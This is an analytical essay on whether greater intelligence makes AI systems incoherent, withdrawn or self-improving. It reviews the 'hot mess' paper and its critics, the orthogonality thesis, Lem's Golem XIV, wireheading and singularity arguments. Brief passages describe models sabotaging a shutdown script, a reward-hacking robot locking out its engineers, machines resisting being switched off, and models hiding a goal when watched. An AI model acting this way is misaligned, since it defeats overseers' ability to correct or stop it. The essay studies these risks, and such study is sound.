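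Some trade-offs come from the task itself, so they apply to computers as well as animals. Suppose a system estimates a changing quantity by moving its estimate part of the way towards each new observation. If it moves halfway each time, only 3 percent of the error caused by a real change remains after five observations. If it moves a tenth of the way, 59 percent remains. But moving halfway also makes the estimate more sensitive to noise, giving it about six times as much random variance. A more capable system can still adapt faster and be less affected by noise if it can tell which changes are real, so this trade-off doesn't imply that greater ability makes a system less stable.

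### The hot mess hypothesis

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He was disputing an assumption behind many arguments about AI risk, that a superintelligence would pursue one goal relentlessly. People are apparently the cleverest creatures on the planet, he argued, yet they constantly change their goals and undermine their own plans.

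Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with a small survey. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, describes it in an appendix. Volunteers listed 60 entities: AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked them all by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, which the survey explained as how well an entity's behaviour fits a single fixed goal and how far it avoids undermining itself. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell either group his hypothesis. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower on coherence.

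The survey measures opinions, and the raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. The question also combined having a single goal with pursuing goals well. A woman who raises children, plays chess and campaigns against a new road doesn't have a single goal, but she may be pursuing all three well. A sea anemone's behavior is easier to fit to a single goal because the animal can do so little. Clever animals could also seem incoherent because we don't understand their plans. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* calls Sohl-Dickstein's arguments reasonable but too weak to support his conclusions, which seems fair.

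Even if the hypothesis is right, a less coherent agent could be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggested treating effectiveness as roughly an agent's total capability multiplied by the share of it that works towards the same end. An agent with a capability of 10 and a share of 0.9 would have an effectiveness of 9. One with a capability of 100 and a share of 0.5 would have an effectiveness of 50, and would win most contests against the first.

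### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues replaced opinions with measurements. They gave AI models the same task many times and divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the total variance across all tasks divided by the total error. It runs from 0, when a model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, when its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

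In the coding tasks, for example, developers check a program with unit tests, each of which it passes or fails. A pass counts as an error of 0 and a failure as an error of 1. A model might attempt the same task 30 times.

| Passes on one unit test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 3 of 30 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0 of 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

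The first two rows have the same variance, but the better model's error-incoherence is nine times higher. On any single test of this kind, error-incoherence equals the pass rate.

The same thing can happen over a whole set of tasks. A model with a total error of 0.01, of which 0.009 is variance, has an error-incoherence of 0.9, while a model with a total error of 0.5, of which 0.1 is variance, has an error-incoherence of 0.2. The first model scores as less coherent, even though it is far more reliable and its answers have about a tenth as much variance.

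When there are many tests, however, accuracy doesn't determine error-incoherence. A model that always passes nine tests and always fails the tenth has an error-incoherence of 0. One that passes each of the ten tests 90 percent of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.9. Both pass 90 percent of the time overall, so the measure gives some information about how a model fails, though it doesn't show how often.

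### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 models. The tasks included general knowledge questions (MMLU), postgraduate science questions (GPQA), repairing real software (SWE-bench), and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They generally took at least 30 samples per question. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the samples were three attempts with each of ten randomly chosen sets of worked examples.

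The main finding is that error-incoherence rises as a model reasons longer or takes more actions. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time. When the researchers removed the answer options from the safety questions, they no longer had a clear target from which to measure bias, so they converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning. The answers were more scattered on questions that led to longer reasoning.

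Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the *same* question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

This is the best evidence in the paper, but it doesn't show that thinking longer causes the inconsistency. A model that is unsure may both think longer and give more varied answers. On some questions, a short argument may also be able to support only one answer, while a long argument can support several. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4.

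Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance builds up over a long series of steps unless something corrects it, but this can't be the whole explanation, because bias builds up too. If each step adds a fixed error *b* and an independent random error with variance *s*², then after *n* steps the squared bias is *n*²*b*² and the variance is *ns*². With *b* = 0.01 and *s* = 0.1, error-incoherence starts at 0.99, falls to 0.5 after 100 steps and is about 0.01 after 10,000. For variance to outweigh squared bias over many steps, random errors would have to cause further errors, as when one wrong turn leads a driver to a different set of wrong turns. The paper doesn't test any mechanism.

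Averaging repeated answers reduces their variance. The researchers took 320 samples from o4-mini for each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts. If squared bias and variance both start at 0.1, averaging 32 answers cuts error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.03. Averaging is harder in the real world, because an agent usually can't repeat an action such as deleting a company's files and average the results.

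### Larger models

The results for model size are mixed. As the Qwen3 models got bigger, up to 32 billion parameters, they made fewer mistakes on easy and hard questions alike. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the rise noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function by taking small steps downhill. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned what to aim for faster than they learned to follow a long sequence of steps towards it.

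This experiment tests consistency differently from the others. Its models always took the same step from the same position, so the variance came from different starting points, not repeated attempts. A 5-million-parameter model that moves downhill also differs greatly from a superintelligence that makes plans.

In their blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues take the results as some evidence that future AI failures will resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained the AI to have. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They don't conclude that AI is safe. If developers train a model to pursue a badly chosen goal, it will pursue that goal more consistently as it becomes more capable, so they want more research into this problem.

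### What the critics say

The most detailed criticism came from RobertM (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He first objects to the word "incoherence", which ordinarily describes an agent that is confused and ineffective, because the paper's measure does not depend on how effective the agent is. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. A model with tiny amounts of both bias and variance could count as very incoherent, yet might still be able to take over the world. A commenter adds that the best strategy can be random, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a perfect player's moves vary from game to game.

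RobertM also accuses the paper of selective emphasis. Its abstract highlights settings in which larger models are more incoherent, but in most of the experiments coherence stayed the same or improved with size. As Google's Gemma 3 models got larger, for instance, error-incoherence fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. The complaint is partly fair, because the abstract says that the effect of size depends on the experiment but gives more prominence to the cases that support the hot mess theory.

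His most important objection is that the experiments can't support conclusions about superintelligence. A small model that fails to reach the bottom of the valley has a lot of bias because it lacks the ability, not because it has a different goal. The fear about superintelligence is that a machine will have the ability and the wrong goal. A machine hiding its goal would also behave well on tests, so its answers to science questions would be weak evidence of what it would do with real power.

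One of the paper's authors replied that calling the measure "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The revised blog post refers to incoherence in errors and calls its relationship with model intelligence "inconsistent". A later post, *From drift to hot mess failures*, attributes much of the disagreement to people using "coherence" in several senses, only one of which the paper had studied.

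Another commenter defended the research, arguing that an AI that plans very well but has the wrong goal should fail in consistent ways, because it will keep choosing whatever serves that goal. If capable models fail in inconsistent ways, this is some evidence that they don't have a stable wrong goal. The argument is reasonable for goals that show up in ordinary behaviour, but much weaker for a goal that a model acts on only when nobody is watching.

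### The same answers, measured differently

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the paper's data in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* and found a more basic problem. On multiple-choice questions where the model gives a single letter, the main version of error-incoherence treats the model's average answer as almost identical to its most common answer. If that answer is right, nearly all of the error counts as variance, however rarely the model makes a mistake.

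They demonstrated this by running the original code on made-up answers to a three-option question. A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the maximum incoherence score of 1, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets 0.125. A model that splits its nine answers evenly between the three options, as if it were guessing, gets 0.94, so it counts as more coherent than the model that is nearly always right.

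Graham and colleagues then tried four other measures on the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, including how often two attempts at a question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. In the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest, and the same was true on GPQA. By these measures, larger models are *more* consistent, even on hard questions.

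This seriously weakens the case that size makes models unstable. The explanation that rising accuracy alone can push up error-incoherence doesn't account for everything, because larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. It also doesn't refute the finding about long reasoning, which appeared when accuracy was about the same and in tests with other kinds of answer.

Varied answers may not be a sign of incoherence. Graham and colleagues point out that a question may be ambiguous, or that a model may have no preference between the options. For example, researchers found that some models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work, but the behaviour largely disappeared when other researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. In another case, a model seemed to have preferences about which country's citizens to save, but GPT-4o chose a neutral option every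 time researchers offered one in such comparisons.

### Capability or training?

The best way to separate the effects of capability from those of training is to train copies of one model differently. Graham and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1. They wrote 175 short questions that were unlikely to be ambiguous or to leave a model indifferent between answers, such as whether it is safe to drive after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times. Another AI model then grouped the answers so that one person couldn't sincerely hold answers from two different groups.

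The researchers report the result as an effective number of positions. Twenty compatible answers count as 1 position, an even split between two incompatible answers counts as 2, and a split of 19 to 1 counts as about 1.2. Sixteen standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06. A copy of GPT-4.1 given extra training on insecure code averaged about 2.4. Asked 20 times to describe itself, this copy gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 took the same position every time.

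The insecure-code copy's score on school arithmetic also fell from 94 to 78 percent, so lost ability might explain some of its inconsistency. But another copy, trained on harmless-looking facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, was also inconsistent despite scoring 95 percent in arithmetic. It was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who *it* was. Two other copies, trained on politically slanted answers about economics, became less consistent without losing any arithmetic ability. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data brought their consistency back to normal.

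These experiments show that training can make a model much less stable without making it more capable. They don't show that capability has no effect, and Graham and colleagues don't claim that the standard models are coherent in general. Graham and colleagues used short questions, and most of the models answered without extended reasoning. Hägele and colleagues found the most inconsistency under the opposite conditions.

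Still, the evidence points mostly to training as the cause of instability. Copies of the same model differed in consistency even when their arithmetic scores were almost equal. On Graham and colleagues' four other measures, the largest models were more consistent than the smallest. If greater intelligence unavoidably brought instability, as it brought shorter lives in the fruit flies, the largest models should have been the least consistent.

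More capable systems may still fail more often, because people give them longer tasks. A model that makes a fatal mistake on 1 percent of steps will fail about 10 percent of ten-step tasks. A better model that makes one on 0.2 percent of steps will fail about 18 percent of hundred-step tasks. Users will see the second model fail almost twice as often, even though it makes one-fifth as many fatal mistakes per step.

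## Whether more intelligent systems might withdraw

A system might stop working, or stop dealing with people, while still able to do both. This differs from instability, in which a system keeps working but erratically. Some writers have imagined very intelligent machines withdrawing in this way. If withdrawal came with greater intelligence, a superintelligence might do us little good and perhaps little harm.

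A capable mind could withdraw for several unrelated reasons. It could lose interest in the goals its makers gave it. It could satisfy its goals without working, by altering its own reward, which AI researchers call *wireheading*. Or it could fail to cope, like a person too depressed to get out of bed.

### Golem XIV

In *Golem XIV*, published in English in *Imaginary Magnitude*, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined computers that lose interest in the work they were built for. The Pentagon spends a fortune on a series of computers to plan its wars. Golem VI commands a military exercise and defeats a staff of the best West Point graduates. Golem XII refuses to work with a general after assessing his IQ. Golem XIV announces its "total disinterest" in American military supremacy, and doesn't change its mind when officials threaten to dismantle it. Honest Annie, a more powerful machine, stops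 responding to anyone after nine months of education. Golem XIV lectures to scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but eventually it falls silent too.

The story depends on the premise that greater intelligence draws minds away from their makers' goals, whoever builds them and however they work. Lem has a witness tell the official inquiry that "the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave". A rival computer that another company built for the Army also turns to philosophy, and tells Congress that geopolitics is nothing compared with the nature of existence.

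Even in the story, though, intelligence doesn't remove every goal. Golem loses its loyalty to the Pentagon but keeps an intense curiosity, which the narrator calls the only trait it shares with people. If intelligence removed whatever goals a mind started with, it is hard to see why that curiosity would survive.

In a later comment on the book, Lem said that readers should take Golem's parting from humanity with tongue in cheek, so it wasn't a forecast. He also said that writing the lectures had led him to conclude that a brain can be separated from a personality. That idea fits better with the view that intelligence and motives can vary independently.

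### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom defends that view, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at planning and prediction. A planner needs a goal, but the same skill can serve many goals. A chess program that searches for the best move could search just as thoroughly for the quickest way to lose if a programmer reversed the scores it gives to positions. Bostrom's own example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

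He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is worth doing, and that this knowledge would change its goals. The objection fails if the philosopher David Hume was right that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. Bostrom argues that the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong, because a mind might have another desire strong enough to override what it had learned, or might be an excellent planner but lack whatever faculty lets people grasp moral facts.

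Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. We may call this irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning his week. So even if a truly rational machine would never count sand, we could not infer from this what a very capable machine would do.

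Another objection is that a machine able to reflect on its goals might reject them. But a mind has to judge a proposed change by the goals it already has. Most parents, for example, would refuse a pill that made them happy but indifferent to their children. Bostrom argues that an agent usually has a reason to keep its final goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He lists exceptions, such as changing a goal to win a partner's trust, and notes that people often let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are.

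A Golem that cared about American supremacy would therefore see its own boredom as a threat to that goal and try to prevent it. The story is more believable if the Pentagon failed to give Golem that goal and the earlier tests didn't reveal the failure. The problem would then be bad training rather than too much intelligence.

Cegłowski rejects the orthogonality thesis because he thinks complex minds are likely to have complex motives. He expects a machine built to make paper clips to spend its time writing poems about them instead. MIRI replies that a corporation can do complicated things for the simple goal of maximising its value. If a system compares two plans by the number of paper clips each will produce, it will choose to build a factory rather than write a poem. This shows that a complex mind can have a simple goal, but a system that learns its goals from human writing may well end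 up with many goals.

The thesis is also only about what is possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it doesn't imply that any particular goal would be easy to give to a machine. The thesis even allows for a machine like Golem, since contemplating the universe is a goal too. It refutes the claim that intelligence must lead to withdrawal, but the goals of real machines will depend on how people build them.

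### Cegłowski's roommate

Cegłowski offers his roommate as an example of great ability with little ambition. The roommate was the smartest person Cegłowski had ever met, and spent his time smoking cannabis and playing the video game World of Warcraft. Cegłowski suggests that a superintelligent AI might likewise do very little.

The roommate is a good counterexample to the claim that every intelligent agent will try to improve itself or take over the galaxy. He is much weaker evidence that intelligence causes withdrawal, because one brilliant idle man doesn't show that brilliant people are idle more often than others. He is also a fairly good example of the orthogonality thesis, which Cegłowski rejects, because he combined high intelligence with modest goals.

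MIRI replies that companies have an obvious financial reason to build systems that solve practical problems rather than ones that only play World of Warcraft. Developers would discard or retrain an idle system. This selection could work even if most attempts failed. If nine out of ten training runs produced an idle system, a company that made 20 independent attempts would still have an 88 percent chance of getting at least one that worked.

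Developers can select only for what they can observe, so a machine might work well during training and stop afterwards, as Honest Annie did. But Genewein and colleagues point out that a digital system can be copied along with its memories and restored from a backup. If a useful model went silent after a year, its developers could restart an earlier copy and try changing its training. Withdrawal would therefore be a lasting obstacle only if it happened nearly every time developers tried.

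MIRI also argues that AI systems are unlikely to have limited ambitions by default, because maximisation is easier to specify than laziness. A designer can specify "make as much money as possible" with one quantity, but would have to define "reasonable" to specify "make a reasonable amount and then stop". This argument applies better to a system whose designers write down its goal than to a language model, whose training text includes writing by unambitious people.

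An idle machine might still do harm. A system that wanted only to play a game for the next thousand years would need computers and electricity, and would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Bostrom makes the general point that most goals that extend into the future are easier to achieve if the agent is still around. In Lem's story, the narrator of the afterword suspects that Honest Annie, who ignores people, foiled a group of terrorists. He compares her attitude to that of someone at work who waves flies away and swats them if they keep coming back.

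### Wireheading

The term "wireheading" comes from experiments in which animals pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an implanted wire. An AI that learns from rewards might find a similar shortcut. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for every room it cleans. If it could edit its point total, it might award itself the maximum and stop cleaning.

Whether it would do so depends on what it wants. If it wants clean rooms, a false total is useless to it, so it has a reason to keep the counter accurate. Training a system with rewards doesn't guarantee that it will want the rewards themselves. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for having children, but many people don't want any.

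If the robot does want the points, it may still have reason to act after it has edited the total. Suppose the altered counter adds 1 point a day, and each day there is a 1 percent chance that an engineer will notice and fix it permanently. The robot can expect about 100 points. If it could cut the daily risk to 0.01 percent by locking the engineers out, it could expect about 10,000. A robot that values points equally whenever they arrive therefore has a strong reason to protect its reward.

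An impatient robot has much less reason to lock out the engineers. If each day counts half as much as the day before, its expected total is 1.98 points with the higher risk and 2.00 with the lower one. Locking them out would raise the total by only 1 percent, so even a small drawback could outweigh the gain.

Wireheading leads to passivity when a system gives little weight to future reward, or when its reward is already at its maximum and nothing it does could make that reward safer. A system that gives more weight to future reward, and could lose it, would stay active to protect it. A cleaning robot might even keep cleaning, because stopping would attract its engineers' attention. A reward with no upper limit would also keep such a system active, since storing ever larger numbers takes ever more memory.

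### Intelligence and mental health in people

Cegłowski also suggests that anything much smarter than a person might be "crippled by existential despair". People provide the only direct evidence about whether intelligence makes it harder to cope.

*High intelligence* (Karpinski, Kolb and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known evidence linking high intelligence to mental illness. It surveyed 3,715 members of American Mensa, a society for people who have scored in the top 2 percent on an intelligence test (usually an IQ of about 132 or higher), and compared the disorders they reported with national averages. One of the researchers, quoted in PsyBlog's *Why Smart People Are Prone To Mental Illness*, said that 20 percent of the members had a diagnosed anxiety disorder, compared with just over 10 percent of Americans. She said members were two to four times as likely as average to be diagnosed with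 the conditions in the study.

But Mensa members aren't a random sample of intelligent people, because they chose to take a test and join a society. Scientific American's *Bad News for the Highly Intelligent* reports that the researchers emailed them the survey, so they also chose whether to answer. Suppose 10 percent of highly intelligent people have an anxiety disorder, the same as everyone else. If those with a disorder were 1.5 times as likely to join Mensa and, once members, 1.5 times as likely to answer, they would make up 20 percent of respondents, double the actual rate, even though intelligence had no effect.

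*High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders* (Williams, Peyre and colleagues, 2022) used UK Biobank, a large health research database, to compare 16,137 people whose general factor scores were at least two standard deviations above the British average with people whose scores were within two standard deviations of it. The highly intelligent group was not more prone to mental disorders. UK Biobank's participants are volunteers too, but both groups came from the same pool, which makes this a much fairer comparison than one between Mensa members and a whole country.

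Other research has similar findings, except on bipolar disorder. *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders*, a study of a whole population of men, found that the risk of a diagnosis in primary care fell steadily as ability rose, with no increase at the top. The pattern also appeared when the researchers compared brothers, so family background probably doesn't explain it. The link was not strong for affective psychosis, which includes bipolar disorder. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a review, describes two long-term studies in which people with high abilities had a greater risk of bipolar disorder but a lower risk of anxiety, depression and schizophrenia. The review urges caution, partly because one of the studies counted anyone with an IQ above 115, or about one person in six, as having high abilities.

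The better studies don't show that very intelligent people are generally more anxious and depressed, which removes the main empirical reason to expect despair in more intelligent machines. We still can't infer from these studies how a machine would cope, because human mental illness depends on human brains and lives.

### Solipsistic superintelligence

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) uses "solipsistic superintelligence" to mean an extremely capable system whose designers treated the world as a fixed source of feedback. The designers assumed that the system's surroundings wouldn't react to it, that the future would resemble its training data, and that other people and machines were patterns to predict rather than players who could change their strategy. Although solipsism is the belief that only one's own mind exists, the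 term doesn't mean a machine that has withdrawn into itself.

Trivedi and colleagues describe a scenario in which rival AI assistants make extra restaurant bookings so that their users are sure to get a table. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and pricing programs raise prices to match the false demand. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables and hundreds of people are unable to eat, even though each assistant has done its job perfectly. Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of strategy self-undermining, because the harder a system exploits a pattern, the faster everyone else changes their behaviour and destroys the pattern.

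Such a system is active, perhaps too active, and people may be the ones who withdraw. Trivedi and colleagues warn that people resist, evade or withdraw from arrangements they no longer consider legitimate.

Genewein and colleagues answer that maximising the Legg-Hutter score wouldn't in principle produce a solipsistic system. The score covers all computable tasks, including cooperative ones and ones in which the environment keeps changing. In a footnote, they accept that avoiding solipsistic superintelligence is an important practical problem, and that it will probably require more than today's tests, which are mostly static. (Joel Leibo is an author of both papers.)

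The answer is correct but limited, because the score gives very little weight to an environment as complicated as a city full of people who react to one another. A system could therefore score well and still handle such a city badly. The footnote's advice about training and testing is more useful than the appeal to the score.

### AI systems that stop

Some AI systems can already end a conversation. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* announced this ability for the two models in the company's consumer chat service. It is meant for rare, extreme cases of persistently harmful or abusive users, and Anthropic developed it mainly as part of its work on whether AI systems might have welfare. A forum post, *Anthropic lets Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations*, quotes the company's earlier finding that Claude tended to end potentially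 harmful interactions and showed apparent distress when users persisted.

Leaving an abusive conversation is withdrawal in a narrow sense, but it isn't evidence that intelligence causes withdrawal, because Anthropic chose which models could do this and for what purpose. It also doesn't mean that a model has lost interest in its work, any more than asking an abusive customer to leave means that a shop assistant has.

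AI agents also fail to finish many long tasks, usually in ways that look like a lack of ability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites research in which web agents succeeded at up to 40 to 50 percent of short tasks, but at less than 10 percent when the same tasks came within a longer history of interactions. The agents mostly lost track of the goal and got stuck repeating unproductive steps, whereas a bored agent would be more likely to stop.

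*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) gives a more detailed breakdown, using language models to classify 6,967 mistakes from failed attempts at software engineering and computer tasks. About 69 percent were errors in acting or planning, and agents rarely noticed and corrected their first mistake. Better planning and error-checking should reduce such failures, so more capable agents should have fewer of them on tasks of the same length.

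AI models are also generally finishing more work over time, as the sharp rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index shows. This is some evidence against withdrawal at current levels of ability, but companies mostly release models that work, so the scores can't show how often training produces idle ones. A better test would let weaker and stronger models stop at any time without penalty, and check whether the stronger ones stopped more often on tasks that both could do.

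## Whether an intelligence explosion needs a measure of intelligence

If capable machines keep working, some will probably work on building better machines, and I. J. Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion rests on this possibility. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

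Good's premises need only dominance, and he relies on the idea of greater intelligence only in his conclusion. But "better machines" must mean machines that are better at designing machines, because a machine that had improved only at chess would end the series of improvements. The premises therefore support a conclusion about design skill. For an explosion of general intelligence, gains in design skill would have to improve other abilities too.

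### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), spells out the steps. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. All three terms rank machines by intelligence. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long, meaning within centuries.
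2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", which are things that stop people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. A war, a ban or a lack of interest could be a defeater.

Chalmers defends the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which engineers could in principle copy in software. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it faster. For the second premise, he argues that developers will probably build AI by a method they can extend, such as machine learning. Copying a brain, for example, can't be extended in this way, because a more accurate copy isn't cleverer.

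The third premise, Good's step, is that a machine more intelligent than its creator builds a successor ahead of it by a similar margin, the successor does the same, and the series eventually reaches AI++. This depends on what Chalmers calls a *proportionality thesis*, which holds that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent machines rises in proportion. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who started the series. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent.

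### When "exponential" is empty

"Ten percent more intelligent" has meaning only on a ratio scale, which intelligence tests don't provide. Chalmers grants that if the argument for an intelligence explosion works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled measure, such as the logarithm of the first.

Suppose researchers fit an ability score, *C*, to AI models' test results, and the best model's *C* rises by one unit a year. A second group publishes e^*C* instead, and a third publishes the square root of *C*.

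| Year | *C* | e^*C* | √*C* | Predicted score on a test of difficulty 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.00 | 18% |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.41 | 38% |
| 3 | 3 | 20.1 | 1.73 | 62% |
| 4 | 4 | 54.6 | 2.00 | 82% |

The first group reports steady progress, the second reports that intelligence multiplies by 2.7 every year, and the third reports a slowdown. Yet all three rank the models in the same order.

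They also predict the same test results. The first group uses σ(*C* − *D*), which is the formula behind Epoch's index without the slope, where *D* is the test's difficulty and σ is the same S-shaped curve. If we write *E* for e^*C* and *F* for e^*D*, the same prediction is *E*/(*E* + *F*). In year 3, that is 20.1/(20.1 + 12.2), or 62 percent, as before. No test result could therefore show that one group's curve is right and the others' are wrong. If test results are the only evidence, "intelligence is growing exponentially" describes only the choice of scale.

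Chalmers responds by allowing only measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence well enough. We may judge by intuition that the gap between a mouse and a person is bigger than the gap between two people, but we can't distinguish a 10 percent gain from a 5 percent gain that way. The third premise depends on such differences.

Quantities with real units don't have this problem. If a machine finishes a job in half the time or for half the money, the halving doesn't depend on anyone's theory of intelligence. Chalmers describes a *speed explosion*, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 version, computing speed doubles every two years while people design the chips. Once machines design them, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the designers now think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and the infinite series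 fits into four years. Physics rules out infinitely many doublings, and faster designers don't make chip factories faster. But every number in the argument is a length of time, so anyone could check it by timing the doublings.

### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers also offers a version of his argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs some capacity *G*, such as programming ability, and some capacity *H* that we care about, such as skill at scientific reasoning. The argument goes as follows:

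1. We can create systems with more *G* than we have.
2. Whenever one system in the resulting series has more *G* than another, its ability to create systems with *G* is greater by at least the same ratio.
3. A large enough increase in *G* can produce any desired increase in *H*.
4. So, in the absence of defeaters, *G* will explode and take *H* with it.

This answers the objection that there is no single thing called intelligence, but the argument still needs a scale. Suppose the best system each machine can build has ten times its own *G*, so the series runs 10, 100, 1,000. The system at 100 has ten times as much *G* as the system at 10, and the best it can build (1,000) has ten times as much as the best the other can build (100), so step 2 holds. Now replace *G* with its logarithm, so the series runs 1, 2, 3. The second system has twice as much as the first, but the best it can build (3)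 has only 1.5 times as much as the best the first can build (2), so step 2 fails even though the machines haven't changed.

The argument is therefore clearest when *G* has a unit of its own, such as the number of copies of a given AI programmer that a data centre can run. Step 3 is less demanding because it doesn't compare ratios and needs only a connection between the two abilities.

Whether that connection exists is an empirical question. Abilities correlate among people and among today's AI models, but Chalmers warns that correlations found in people may not hold in machines. He finds it more plausible that an explosion in design skill would spread to science than to happiness. He also points out that *G* only has to improve the ability to *create* systems with *H*, not *H* in the same system. For example, a programmer who is bad at Go can write a program that plays it very well. A machine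 with very uneven abilities could therefore start an explosion if it were good at designing machines.

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three groups. Structural obstacles, such as diminishing returns, would stop *G* from amplifying itself. Correlation obstacles would let *G* grow without anything interesting growing with it. Manifestation obstacles would stop people or machines from using abilities they have, and the withdrawal that Lem imagined would be one. Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation, or deliberate prevention, is the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen.

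### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea. He attacks the assumption that it will grow so fast for so long. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad compares such curves to a famous projection from 1960, according to which the world's population would become infinite by 2026. He gives five reasons for doubt:

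- *The claim is extraordinary*, so it needs very strong evidence.
- *Good ideas become harder to find.* A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chip researchers kept computers improving at the usual rate from 1971 to 2014 only by making up for an 18-fold fall in their own productivity.
- *One bottleneck is enough to slow everything.* If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process is only ten times faster.
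- *Physical limits apply.* The transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- *Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.* In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had suggested that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough to separate designing a computer from designing "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that it conflates intelligence with design skill, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design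 a computer. Both criticisms are right, though the second matters less for the version with *G* and *H*, which is about design skill from the start.

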